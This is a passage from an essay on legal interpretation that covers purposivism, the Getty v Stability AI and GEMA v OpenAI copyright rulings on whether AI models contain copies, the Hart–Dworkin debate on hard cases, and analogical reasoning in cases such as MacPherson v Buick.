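The Alliance also argued that even if the Act covered cloned embryos, Parliament must have meant to ban their creation, because the Act prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. The Lords answered that the new technique replaces the nucleus of an egg, and an egg is not an embryo. They had read the definition of an embryo generously, but they read the prohibition strictly. Both readings fit a policy of licensing research, but a critic could fairly ask why the exact words mattered for the prohibition and not for the definition.

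Lord Bingham also reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because it did not know that such embryos were possible. A commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust calls this "complete rubbish", arguing that some forms of cloning in mammals were well known by 1990 and that nuclear replacement appears in the 1984 Warnock Report, from the official inquiry that led to the Act. This is a serious objection, because a court should establish that facts are new before applying the test for new facts. But even if Parliament knew about the technique, it seems more likely that it drafted the Act carelessly than that it chose to require a licence for every other embryo in a laboratory and none for this kind.

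Judges can also disagree about how to apply the test, as they did in Lord Wilberforce's own case. The Abortion Act 1967 permitted abortions only when performed by a doctor, and hospitals had since adopted a method in which nurses carried out much of the procedure on a doctor's instructions. Lord Wilberforce thought his test ruled out extending the Act to this method, but three of the five judges disagreed.

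Parliament removed fertilisation from the definition of an embryo in 2008, though it kept the phrase "a live human embryo". Scientists have since used stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos, without egg or sperm, and the new definition does not settle whether these are embryos.

### Copies inside an AI model

An English High Court judge applied the same test to AI in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, partly on some of Getty's photographs. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty relied instead on a 1988 Act that prohibits importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy".

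Stability argued that an article must be a physical object. In 1988 that definition would have covered every electronic copy, since people kept them on floppy disks and magnetic tape. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an article can be intangible. She reasoned that cloud storage belongs to the same genus of facts as the older kinds of storage, and that including it would serve the Act's purpose, "the protection of copyright owners". Stability objected that Parliament already knew about electronic copies in 1988, but she answered that nobody had yet invented intangible storage, so Parliament could not have left it out deliberately.

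Getty still lost, because the judge held that the model is not an infringing copy. Both sides accepted that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not store the photographs. Getty argued that this did not matter, because the developers had copied photographs to make the model. Otherwise, it argued, a company could do the copying abroad and import the results. The judge ruled that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some time. An earlier court had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it held copied data, but Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph.

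A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, in a case about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that simple questions, such as asking for a song's refrain, had produced the lyrics, and that the court considered the texts too long and complex for this to be coincidence. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that made up the copy. The court disagreed, finding the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and saying that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025).

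The Munich court relied more on the law's broad wording than on its purpose. European Union law covers reproduction by any means and in any form, and PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges thought it irrelevant that a model holds the lyrics only as probabilities. German law also allows some copying for data mining, but *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception only to assembling the training data, not to training the model. The blog TechnoLlama described the evidence as underwhelming. One output matched 25 consecutive words of a song, another just over 70, and some as few as 15.

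The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the English case the parties agreed that the model did not store the photographs, whereas in the German case they disputed whether the models stored the lyrics. A judge could accept both decisions and hold that a model contains copies only of the works it has memorised.

However, the meaning of "contain" is still unsettled. Someone with a song on a floppy disk can point to the file, but nobody can point to the lyrics in a language model, even though the model can recite them when asked the right question. The same is true of a person who knows a song by heart, and people do not call her memory a copy. Before language models, nobody needed to decide whether a machine contains a text that it can recite but that is not stored in any identifiable place.

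Neither dispute is over. In December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on a question about which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. In July 2026 the Munich court again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". According to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de, that judgment was not final and the OpenAI ruling was still under appeal. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright.

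### Which purpose, and how broadly stated

In *Getty* the judge described the purpose of the 1988 Act in two ways. She said it was to protect copyright owners when she extended "article" to intangible things, but to protect them against infringement "involving copying" when she refused to treat the model as an infringing copy. The first description would have helped Getty on both questions, but the second helped Stability on the question that decided the case.

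Critics of purposivism have long complained that a judge can state a law's purpose at any level of generality. Congress may have passed the law in *McBoyle* to stop the theft of cars, to stop thieves from escaping across state lines, or to protect property. The airplane falls outside the first purpose and inside the other two. The most general purpose is the one Fuller ascribed to law as a whole, which Schauer describes as the reasonable regulation and organisation of human conduct. A judge who appeals to this purpose can justify almost any result that seems reasonable. Schauer thinks Hart, even after his concession, would have stopped at the purpose of the particular rule.

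Most laws also have more than one purpose. On Fuller's account, a car is an easy case because it threatens both quiet and safety. A silent electric scooter threatens only safety. The war truck threatens neither, but it might conflict with a third purpose if the council wanted to keep the park looking natural. Fuller's account therefore implies that a case becomes hard when a rule's purposes support different answers, and telling a judge to follow the purpose does not help the judge choose among them.

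As Easterbrook argued, legislatures choose limits as well as aims. A council that bans vehicles to reduce noise has not also banned brass bands. The Supreme Court wrote in 1987 that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs".

Purposivists accept the example of the brass band. Hart and Sacks said judges must not give words a meaning they will not bear, and "vehicle" cannot mean a trombone. Purposivists can also use a statute's limits as evidence of its purpose, which partially answers the problem of generality. A judge should reject any statement of purpose too broad to explain why the legislature stopped where it did. "Protecting copyright owners" is too broad, because copyright law lets anyone study a photograph and imitate its style, even if the photographer objects. "Protecting owners against copying" explains what the law forbids and what it allows.

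This method works well when the remaining statements of purpose lead to the same result. Whether Parliament wanted to protect embryos, control research or reassure the public, it had the same reasons to regulate cloned embryos as fertilised ones, and only four words of the Act counted against this. But in *Getty*, more than one statement passes the test, and they support different results. Parliament restricted imports partly so that people could not escape the law by making their copies abroad. Getty says that Stability's model is a product of such copying, while Stability says that the law only stops people from importing copies and that its model is not a copy.

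## Whether a hard case has an answer before it is decided

Getty and Stability AI each argue that the 1988 Act already supports them, although more than one account of its purpose fits the text. On Hart's view, they may both be wrong, because the law may have left the question open for a judge to decide. Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded Hart as professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, held that one side nearly always has a right to win, even if lawyers never agree on which one. Their dispute began in 1967, and other philosophers have continued it since both men died.

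### Why Hart thought judges must choose

Hart gave his reasons in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*. People who make rules do not know every future combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the situations they fail to foresee. If the world had a finite number of features, and legislators knew all the ways these could combine, they could provide for every case in advance and judges could apply the rules mechanically. Because they cannot, the judge who decides about the toy car in the park makes the council's aim more definite than it was.

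According to Hart, the judge asks whether the toy car resembles the clear case, an ordinary car, closely enough in the ways that matter. The aims of the rule and the rest of the legal system help show which resemblances matter. The decision therefore need not be arbitrary, but Hart still calls it a choice, because a judge could reasonably defend more than one answer.

Hart thought legislators should not want to remove this choice even as an ideal. With a fixed list of conditions for "vehicle", they would be settling future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The rule would then keep out some things they would gladly have let into the park. If they leave the question open, an official can answer it later, knowing the facts and seeing which interests conflict. Until then people cannot be sure what the rule requires, and Hart thought every legal system has to balance that certainty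 against the benefit of deciding later.

Hart placed himself between formalists, who play down the need for choice, and rule-sceptics, who think that talk of rules only hides it. Some sceptics argued that a rule cannot bind anyone if its exceptions cannot all be listed. Hart replied that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." His example is a man who promises to visit a friend and then has to look after someone dangerously ill. The man has a good reason to break his promise, but a rule can still require people to keep promises.

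Other sceptics said that the law is whatever the highest court says it is, since nobody can overrule that court. Hart compared the court to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's decision is final, but it can be wrong, because the scorer has a duty to apply the scoring rule. If the scorer could award points at will, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Judges likewise make mistakes when they depart from the settled core of a rule. Outside the core, Hart thought, there may be nothing for them to get wrong. He wrote that a question may arise "to which there is no answer—only answers" on matters such as whether the British Parliament could abolish itself and give its powers to the Manchester Corporation, or could permanently give up only some of its powers.

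### The heir who murdered his grandfather

In 1880 Francis Palmer, a farmer in New York State, made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and almost everything else to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was sixteen and feared that his grandfather would change the will, poisoned him. Elmer served four years in prison for murder. He claimed the farm, and the daughters sued to stop him. No New York statute disqualified a murderer from inheriting. The New York Supreme Court, which is not the state's highest court, suggested in 1887 that the legislature might want to pass one, but concluded that "we cannot declare it".

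The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that ruling two years later in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Judge Earl admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, "give this property to the murderer", but he avoided that result in two ways. First, he imagined asking the legislators whether they had meant to reward a murderer, and was sure they would have said no. Holmes and Lord Bingham later refused to make this kind of guess. Second, he held that general maxims of the common law control every statute, and that one of them forbids people to profit from their own wrongs. The United States Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1886, when it said that a murderer could not collect the insurance on his victim's life.

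Judge Gray dissented. He thought the legislature had specified exactly how people may make, change and revoke wills, and had left the courts no room to add conditions. He also argued that Elmer had already been punished under criminal law, and that taking away the farm would punish him again.

Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, used the case against Hart. He argued that a rule either applies or does not, so if a statute requires three witnesses, a will with two is invalid. A principle has weight and counts towards a result without guaranteeing it. The principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs still holds even though they sometimes do, as when a trespasser stays on someone's land long enough to acquire a right to it. Earl treated this principle as something he had to follow, although no legislature had enacted it. If such principles belong to the law, a judge who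 finds no rule that settles a case may still have law to apply, so Hart could not infer from a gap in the rules that the judge was free to choose.

*Riggs* does not prove this by itself. Endicott (2001), in *Are there any Rules?*, offers two other explanations that a defender of rules could accept. New York's rules may have given judges a power to depart from a statute for reasons of conscience, or the court may have abandoned the law, as Gray believed. Hart replied in a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994 after his death. Endicott reports that Hart saw *Riggs* as a case where a principle outweighed a rule, so that rules also have weight and differ from principles only in degree. Hart could therefore accept that principles are part of the law, but he still denied that they always settle what the law requires.

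The decision's history also leaves some doubt about how firmly the principle belonged to the law in 1889. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, most American courts at first refused to follow *Riggs* because they worried that judges were taking over the legislature's work. Earl noted that the French civil code expressly barred murderers from inheriting, and that New York's lawmakers knew this and had not copied it. He inferred that they thought the common law already dealt with the matter, but Gray could have inferred that they did not want the bar.

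*Riggs* is an awkward test of what to do when words give no guidance, because nobody doubted that Elmer was the grandson named in the will. Fuller's example has the same problem, since the passenger was clearly asleep. Dworkin's later example is closer to open texture, because the judges had to decide how far an accepted idea extended.

### The mother at the hospital

In October 1973 a road accident in Suffolk injured Mrs McLoughlin's husband and two of her children, and killed her daughter Gillian. Mrs McLoughlin was at home, two miles away. About an hour later a man who had been driving behind the family's car told her what had happened and took her to the hospital. There she saw her other daughter through a window, crying and covered in dirt and oil, and heard her son screaming. She sued the lorry drivers responsible and their vehicles' owners for the severe shock and depression she said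 she suffered as a result.

English courts had compensated people for shock at seeing a close relative hurt, or at coming upon the scene immediately afterwards, but never someone who first saw the victims in hospital. The trial judge ruled against the plaintiff because he thought nobody could reasonably have foreseen her injury. The Court of Appeal thought the injury was foreseeable but still ruled against her. One judge held that the drivers owed her a duty of care but that public policy barred her from recovering damages, and another held that they owed a duty only to people on or near the road.

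Mrs McLoughlin won in the House of Lords in *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1982). Lord Wilberforce described how the law had grown case by case. If a mother could recover damages for fear for herself, judges could hardly refuse her when she feared for the children beside her. If a father could recover after watching a car run over his child, they could hardly refuse a father who was nearby and ran to help.

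Dworkin worked through the case in *Law's Empire* (1986), using the method he had introduced in his 1975 article "Hard Cases". He imagines a judge, Hercules, with unlimited time and ability. Hercules looks for principles that fit the community's past legal decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them. If several sets of principles fit, he chooses the one that shows those decisions in the best moral light. As Endicott summarises the theory, a statement of law is true if it follows from the interpretation that best fits and justifies the community's whole legal history.

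Hercules can reject the principle that only physical injury deserves compensation, since earlier courts had awarded damages for shock. He can also reject a principle that allows compensation for shock suffered at the scene but never for shock suffered later, because although it may match the decisions, it has no moral reason behind its distinction. Dworkin sets aside an economic reading, which would award damages whenever this reduced the total cost of accidents, because he thinks judges should enforce people's rights, not pursue the community's wealth. A principle that makes careless people pay for every consequence, however unlikely, conflicts with the many accident cases in which courts limited damages to foreseeable harm.

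Two principles are left. One gives people a right to compensation for any injury that a careless person could reasonably have foreseen. The other gives them the same right except where it would impose a financial burden far out of proportion to the wrong. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites this passage as an example of precedent fitting more than one plausible rule. Hercules must decide which principle is more just. Dworkin accepts that judges with different moral convictions will disagree about this, but he thinks each is trying to work out what the law already is.

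The Law Lords disagreed. Lord Scarman thought that foreseeability should be the test, and that Parliament should impose any limit that policy required. Lord Wilberforce wanted the courts to restrict claims according to how close the family tie was, how far the person was from the accident in time and space, and how the person learned of it.

### Speaking as if there were an answer

Mrs McLoughlin's lawyers argued in the House of Lords that she already had a right, not that the court should create one. *Dworkin, Hart, and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective* explains that this matters to Dworkin as an example of how lawyers argue, and judges write, as if a legal question had a single right answer even when no statute or precedent clearly governs it and the profession is deeply divided.

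Hart accepted that judges talk this way in court. In 1961 he had already written that they often present a choice as a discovery. In the postscript he contrasted this ritual language with what judges say when they reflect on their work, and listed several judges, including Holmes and Lord Reid, who had acknowledged that judges sometimes make law. He agreed that judges in a hard case look for principles and analogies in the existing law rather than legislating as they please. But different principles may support competing analogies, and then the judge has to choose between them as a conscientious legislator would.

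Hart has the stronger argument here, because lawyers and judges would talk as if the law already had an answer whether or not it did. Both have reason to avoid admitting that the law does not settle the case. An advocate who admits it is asking the court to impose a new duty on the other side after the event, and a judge who admits it must tell the losing party that she had broken no duty when she acted. Dworkin can reply that a judge also tries to work out which side is right when thinking alone, with no public to persuade. But this doesn't show that the law already contained the answer, since a legislator thinking alone also tries to work out which bill is right, even though none of the bills is law yet.

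Dworkin also argued that judges who make law act undemocratically, since most of them are not elected, and unfairly, since they apply the new law to people who acted before it existed. Hart answered that legislatures often delegate limited law-making powers to officials, and that in a hard case there was no clear law for anyone to rely on. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart*, a set of course notes, adds that people may be just as unsure of the law if judges decide by principles. For example, the Suffolk lorry drivers could not have looked up Hercules's conclusion in 1973. Even if the complaint about unfairness is sound, it shows only that it would be better if hard cases had answers, not that they do.

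Disagreement among judges does not prove Hart right either. Endicott credits Dworkin with showing that deep disagreement about what the law is does not mean that nobody is right. He adds that this removes a bad objection to the claim that right answers exist, but does not support the claim. His example is the custom that men take off their hats in church. Suppose worshippers disagree about whether parents should take off a baby boy's bonnet. Dworkin concluded that no social rule covers babies, since a rule made by people's behaviour could extend no further than their agreement. Endicott thinks the worshippers are asking whether the men's practice gives parents a reason to remove the bonnet, and people who share the practice can disagree about that. One of them may be right, but their disagreement is not evidence that one is. Endicott believes that vagueness leaves some legal questions without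 a right answer.

### When the values conflict

The process of elimination in *McLoughlin* is better evidence for Dworkin's view than the way lawyers talk. It shows that a judge can be mistaken in a hard case, because some principles contradict past decisions and others draw arbitrary lines. Hart could accept this, since he thought the judge's discretion had limits, but he denied that those limits must leave exactly one answer.

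Two sets of principles might fit the record equally well and be equally attractive. Dworkin replied that such ties must be very rare in a developed legal system, because there are so many past decisions and a small difference anywhere could break the tie. This is plausible if a judge can measure fit and justification on one scale, but the legal philosopher John Finnis argued that no such scale exists. He compared the search for the best interpretation to a search for the novel that is both shortest and most romantic. If one interpretation fits the record better and another is more just, more past decisions will not show how much justice makes up for a given loss of fit.

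Dworkin warned that a judge's uncertainty about which interpretation is better does not show that neither is. The point is sound, but Hart's supporters can argue similarly that a judge may feel sure one interpretation is better without the law having contained it. The dispute depends largely on whether moral questions have right answers. Dworkin thought they do, while Hart wrote in the postscript to *The Concept of Law* that legal theory should leave that question open.

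A court, however, can reach the right result without finding the best principle. Mrs McLoughlin wins if careless people must pay for all foreseeable injuries. She also wins if liability is limited to prevent ruin, unless paying relatives who go to the hospital would be ruinous. Someone who could not choose between the two principles might still know that she should win. Similarly, a car is clearly banned from the park whether the ban is for quiet or for safety. Hard cases are therefore more likely to have a right outcome than a right explanation.

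A legal system could also guarantee an outcome by adopting a rule that the person who sues loses whenever the arguments are equal. Every dispute of this kind would then have an answer in advance, at least if judges could agree on when the arguments were equal. But because that answer would come from the rule about ties, Mrs McLoughlin would lose without the court deciding how far a careless driver's duty extends.

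### Reporting the law or adding to it

Endicott imagines a second case with the same facts as *Riggs* reaching the court a month later. Hart would say that the judges should rule against the murderer because *Riggs* is now a precedent. On Dworkin's theory, as Endicott reads it, they should do so because the principles that justified the first decision still hold, and the earlier ruling did not create the daughters' right to the farm. But Dworkin wrote in 1967 that the specific rule against murderers inheriting was new and did not exist until the court decided the case. In *Law's Empire* he rejected a simple contrast between finding law and inventing it, and said that judges in a sense do both and neither.

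In the postscript, Hart observed that a judge who has to make the best moral judgment available will do the same work whether this creates law or reveals it, so he thought the difference had little practical importance for the judge. That seems right for the judge who decides first, but the difference matters to the people who come later. If the law already required the result in *Riggs*, the many courts that refused to follow it were mistaken about the law of wills in their own states, at least where past decisions supported the same principle. If *Riggs* added something to the law, those courts made a different choice, and the murderers who inherited under their rulings were legally entitled to do so.

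Some decisions look more like reports of existing law than others. The principle in *Riggs* was old, and the Supreme Court had applied it to life insurance three years earlier, so Earl had plenty of law to report. The House of Lords had much less in 1991, when it heard claims for shock from relatives of people crushed in the Hillsborough football stadium. It adopted limits like those Lord Wilberforce had proposed, and had to decide who had seen the "immediate aftermath" of a disaster. Mrs McLoughlin had reached the hospital within a couple of hours. Lord Ackner held that a man who identified his brother-in-law's body about eight hours after the disaster had come too late. Hercules could have worked out from earlier cases that two hours was soon enough and that a year was not, but it is hard to see which principle he could have used to decide whether five hours was.

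Hart wrote that when people ask what the law is at such a point, the most a lawyer can usefully offer is often a guarded prediction of what the courts will do. On his view, even someone who understood every earlier decision could at best predict the judges' choice, and even a perfect prediction would not be knowledge of what "immediate aftermath" already meant. If Dworkin is right, someone who understood those decisions well enough could know what the law required before any court had ruled.

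## Reasoning from earlier cases

The Law Lords who decided *McLoughlin v O'Brian* had no statute to interpret, so they turned to earlier decisions about people who had suffered shock. They had to decide whether a mother who first saw her family in hospital was more like those who had won or those who had lost. Lawyers call this reasoning by analogy. Pima Open's *Analogical Reasoning* quotes the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, who says that a court follows a precedent when the new case is the same as the old one, and argues by analogy when the two are only similar.

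In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896), a thief had taken money from a passenger's cabin on a steamboat. New York law made innkeepers repay guests for thefts from their rooms even if the innkeeper had not been careless, but it did not make railways do the same for passengers in sleeping cars. A steamboat carries people overnight, as a sleeping car does, but the state's highest court thought its similarity to an inn mattered more. The law was strict with innkeepers because they had opportunities to rob guests who had paid for a private room, and a steamboat company had the same opportunities. The court called the boat "a floating inn", extended the rule about inns to it, and ruled for the passenger. It distinguished the railway cases, meaning that it declined to follow them because of a relevant difference.

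### Poison, scaffolds and coffee urns

Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, gave the classic account of how judges reason from earlier cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). A judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule behind the first, and applies it to the second. Levi argued that the rule changes as judges apply it, because the later judge decides which facts of the first case were important and may reject the reason the earlier judge gave.

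His main example concerns people injured by products they did not buy from the manufacturer. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), an English court rejected the claim of a mail-coach driver who was lamed when his coach broke down. Wright had promised only the Postmaster General that he would keep the coach in repair. Lord Abinger feared that if the driver could sue, every passenger and passer-by could too. In 1851, in a case about an exploding lamp, another English judge distinguished things dangerous by nature, such as a loaded gun, from things such as a carriage, which become dangerous only through a hidden defect.

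A year later the New York Court of Appeals used a similar distinction in *Thomas v. Winchester*. Mary Ann Thomas's doctor had prescribed extract of dandelion, "a simple and harmless medicine" according to the opinion (reprinted in CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law*). Her husband bought a jar labeled as dandelion from a druggist, but it contained belladonna, a deadly poison. Winchester, who had mislabeled the jar, had no contract with the Thomases. The court accepted that the builder of a faulty wagon would owe nothing to a stranger riding in it when it overturned. But it held Winchester liable because selling poison as medicine put human life in imminent danger.

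At first the court kept this category small. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), an iron wheel on a circular saw broke and killed a man. The judges ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that an iron wheel, unlike poison or gunpowder, is not dangerous by nature. The court also ruled for the maker of a steam boiler that had exploded and damaged a neighbour's property.

*Devlin v. Smith* (1882) was harder to fit into the scheme. A painter died when a ninety-foot scaffold gave way inside the dome of a courthouse. His employer had ordered the scaffold, so the painter had no contract with its builder. A well-made scaffold is safe, unlike a jar of belladonna, but the court held the builder liable because workmen were bound to stand on it and would probably fall if he had built it carelessly. By 1909 the court had extended the category to a bottle of soda water that exploded on ice and a restaurant's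 coffee urn. The judges still described the urn as "inherently" likely to become a great danger "if not carefully and properly constructed", but the same could be said of a carriage, which the category had originally left out.

### The wheel of a Buick

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the defect by a reasonable inspection. In 1915 a federal appeals court had considered a similar accident involving a Cadillac. The court grouped cars with carriages, tables and chairs, which are dangerous only if badly made, and ruled for the manufacturer.

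New York's highest court ruled against Buick the next year in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that *Thomas* might once have covered only things whose normal function is to destroy, but that the scaffold and urn cases had extended the law beyond those. He called a thing dangerous if it was "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made". If the manufacturer also knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again, the manufacturer had to make it carefully. Buick had designed the car to carry three people at up to fifty miles an hour, and the dealer who bought it was almost certain not to use it himself.

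Cardozo still had to explain the saw and boiler cases. The maker of the saw's wheel had pointed out the flaw to a buyer who wanted something cheap, and the wheel had lasted five years. The boiler's maker had expected the buyer to test it. Cardozo therefore kept the results of both cases but gave little weight to the contrast between iron and poison that the judges in *Loop* had relied on. He thought that precedents from the days of the stagecoach, such as the English coach case, did not fit modern travel.

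Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. MacPherson had been driving at eight miles an hour, and Bartlett saw no reason to think a bad wheel was more dangerous at that speed on a car than on a carriage. Cardozo had based his comparison on what the car was built to do rather than what it was doing when the wheel broke, and the earlier cases did not settle whether his comparison or Bartlett's was right.

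After *MacPherson* the category excluded very little, since almost anything that can injure people when badly made could belong to it. Levi saw this as the last stage of a cycle in which judges build up a concept, treat it as fixed for a time, and then find that it breaks down. That stage took decades. Van Detta (2026) argues in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that New York's mid-level appeals court slowed the effect of Cardozo's decision. The federal court changed its mind about the Cadillac in 1919. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in a bottle that a friend had bought for her. By 1946 the highest court of Massachusetts said that the exception had swallowed the rule. Manufacturers now had a general duty to take care not to cause injuries they could foresee.

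### Cases before principles

Cass Sunstein defended analogy in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993). On his account, judges begin with particular cases rather than a theory. They must be consistent, so a judge who treats two cases differently must be able to name a relevant difference between them. Deciding which differences are relevant requires a principle, but a modest one that says little about justice in general. Judges with different theories of justice can therefore agree on it. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

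Three English decisions about lost property illustrate the idea. In 1851 a court let a man keep banknotes he had found on the floor of a shop. In 1896 another court gave a landowner two gold rings that a workman had found in the mud at the bottom of a pool. In 1945 a court awarded a soldier a brooch he had found above a window in a house that the army had requisitioned and the owner had never lived in. *Bad Beginnings* (Alexander, 1996) summarises Sunstein's view that judges can agree the brooch is more like the banknotes than the rings, even if they disagree about John Rawls and Jeremy Bentham.

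Sunstein also holds that only the result of an earlier decision binds later judges. They may find a better reason for that result, as Cardozo did with the saw, and their successors may replace that reason. The method therefore depends on how judges find the principle that links the cases. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) describes this step as the crucial and most difficult one.

### What makes two cases alike

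Larry Alexander, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks judges cannot take this step by analogy. He argues that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge needs a rule or a moral judgment to decide which similarities count. If the speed limit is 55 miles an hour, a Toyota travelling at 65 is like an Acura travelling at 65 and unlike a Honda travelling at 50. A rule about where cars are made would group the same three cars differently. Alexander later developed the argument with Emily Sherwin in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008).

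The brooch was hidden in a crevice, much as the rings were hidden in mud, and this similarity favours the owner of the house. But the owner had never lived there, whereas the landowner controlled the pool, and this difference favours the soldier. The judge must decide whether concealment or control matters more, and comparing the objects more closely will not settle that.

Alexander concludes that a judge can justify a decision only by moral reasoning or by applying a rule that someone with authority has laid down. He rejects the idea that judges can be bound by a principle they extract from past results if nobody laid it down as a rule and they would not otherwise accept it. Precedent is still acceptable in his view, because a court can lay down a rule for later courts to follow.

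Defenders of analogy often compare it with reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy associated with Rawls. Someone using this method adjusts general principles to fit her judgments about particular cases, and revises those judgments when a principle seems more convincing. Alexander thinks the comparison fails because a moral reasoner relies on her own judgments, while a judge reasoning by analogy must accept the decisions of appellate courts. The moral reasoner treats other people's judgments as evidence, so she might trust Harvard's philosophy department more than a Pennsylvania trial court. Cardozo, if he reasoned by analogy, could reinterpret the decisions about the saw and the urn but could not treat either as a mistake. A judge also knows an earlier case only through the facts that another judge chose to report.

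*Bad Beginnings* takes its title from the resulting problem. A principle that fits all the earlier decisions will extend any errors in them to new people. If the decisions were all right, a judge who reasons well about morality will reach results consistent with them anyway.

### Finding a rule and testing it

Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, agrees that an analogy needs a rule but denies that the judge must start with one. On his account, a judge who is unsure how to classify a new case looks at the decided ones and guesses a rule that would sort them. Philosophers call this abduction, and scientists do something similar when they think of a hypothesis to explain an observation. The judge then tests whether the rule gives acceptable results and whether there is a good reason for sorting the cases that way. If the rule fails, she changes it or reconsiders the reason. Once it passes,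 she applies it to the new case by deduction.

Brewer's example of distinguishing is *Mills v. Wyman* (1825). A stranger had cared for a man who was dangerously ill, and the man's father afterwards promised to pay the expenses but broke his promise. Courts normally enforced a promise only if the person making it got something in return, and the father got nothing because the care was already over. In some earlier cases, however, judges had said that a moral obligation was enough. Chief Judge Parker of Massachusetts noticed that in all those cases the person who made the promise had once owed a legal debt, which bankruptcy or some other legal rule had cancelled. He inferred that a moral obligation makes a promise enforceable only if the person once owed such a debt. The father had never owed one, so he did not have to pay.

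Parker's rule fits the decisions he had read, but so would a broader rule that enforced promises by people who had received something of value. The bankrupt debtors had received something of value, while the father had not. In *Webb v. McGowin* (1935), an Alabama court enforced a promise to support a worker who had been crippled while saving the promisor from a falling block of wood. The promisor had owed no earlier debt but had received a great benefit. Brewer accepts that the cases may fit more than one rule, but replies that they still constrain the choice. A rule that enforced promises made on Tuesdays might fit a few cases by luck, but no one could give a reason for it.

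Others think that seeing the similarity comes first. Charles Fried of Harvard described analogy as "a trained, disciplined intuition", a view that Brewer calls mystical because it leaves the intuition unexplained. Schauer, who had been a sceptic like Alexander in the 1990s, offered an explanation with Spellman in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017). They argue that lawyers begin by perceiving a similarity, and what they perceive depends on their knowledge, training and experience. This fits how people often know two cases belong together before they can say why. But Cardozo and Bartlett were both experienced judges, and they saw different likenesses, one to a scaffold and the other to a carriage. Expertise can explain how a judge comes to see a likeness, but she still needs a reason to think it is the right one.

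Alexander can accept much of this, because he agrees that in ethics a judgment about a case may come before any principle. The remaining dispute is over why a judge should give special weight to the judgments of earlier courts. Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, shares Alexander's doubts about the logic but gives a practical answer. Past cases supply a lot of data, and many judges develop the resulting law together over time. A judge who thinks all her predecessors were wrong may be right, but together they have seen more disputes than she has. This is a good reason to be slow to reject a line of decisions, though it is weaker when later judges merely copied the first one.

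### What comparison adds to words and purposes

In areas such as negligence, where judges made most of the law, there may be no statute to interpret. Earlier cases help even where there is a statute, because they show how a court has weighed conflicting purposes. Suppose a court has already allowed bicycles into the park and must now decide about the silent electric scooter, which threatens safety but not quiet. The decision about bicycles shows that some danger is acceptable. If the scooter is no faster or heavier, the judge has a reason to admit it without working out how much safety matters in general. Harvard's *legal reasoning*, a set of teaching materials, makes a similar point, that comparing examples lets a judge consider several purposes and social practices at once.

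Comparison is also part of the other methods. Holmes compared the airplane in *McBoyle* with the cars and motorcycles on Congress's list, and Lord Bingham asked whether a cloned embryo belonged to the same genus as a fertilised one. In both cases, the words or the purpose of the law helped to show which similarities mattered. The United States Supreme Court used a rule's purpose this way in *California v. Carney* (1985), when it decided whether police could search a motor home without a warrant, as they can a car but not a house. The Court treated the motor home as a car. People sleep and cook in a motor home, but its driver can also leave before the police get a warrant, which is partly why the rule for cars exists.

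Sunstein's example of a dog in a restaurant is harder to settle. A statute bans dogs from restaurants but makes an exception for guide dogs, and a police officer brings a drug-sniffing dog into a restaurant at an airport. The exception shows that the legislature would accept a dog near food for the sake of something more important. The police dog has to stay outside if the exception was meant to protect blind people's freedom to eat where others do, but it can come in if the exception was meant to allow any valuable work that only a dog can do.

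## Agreeing on outcomes without agreeing on reasons

Two judges could let the police dog into the restaurant for different reasons. One might think the exception for guide dogs covers any valuable work that only a dog can do. The other might think a rule for customers does not bind an officer on duty. If they rule only that working police dogs may enter, neither has to persuade the other.

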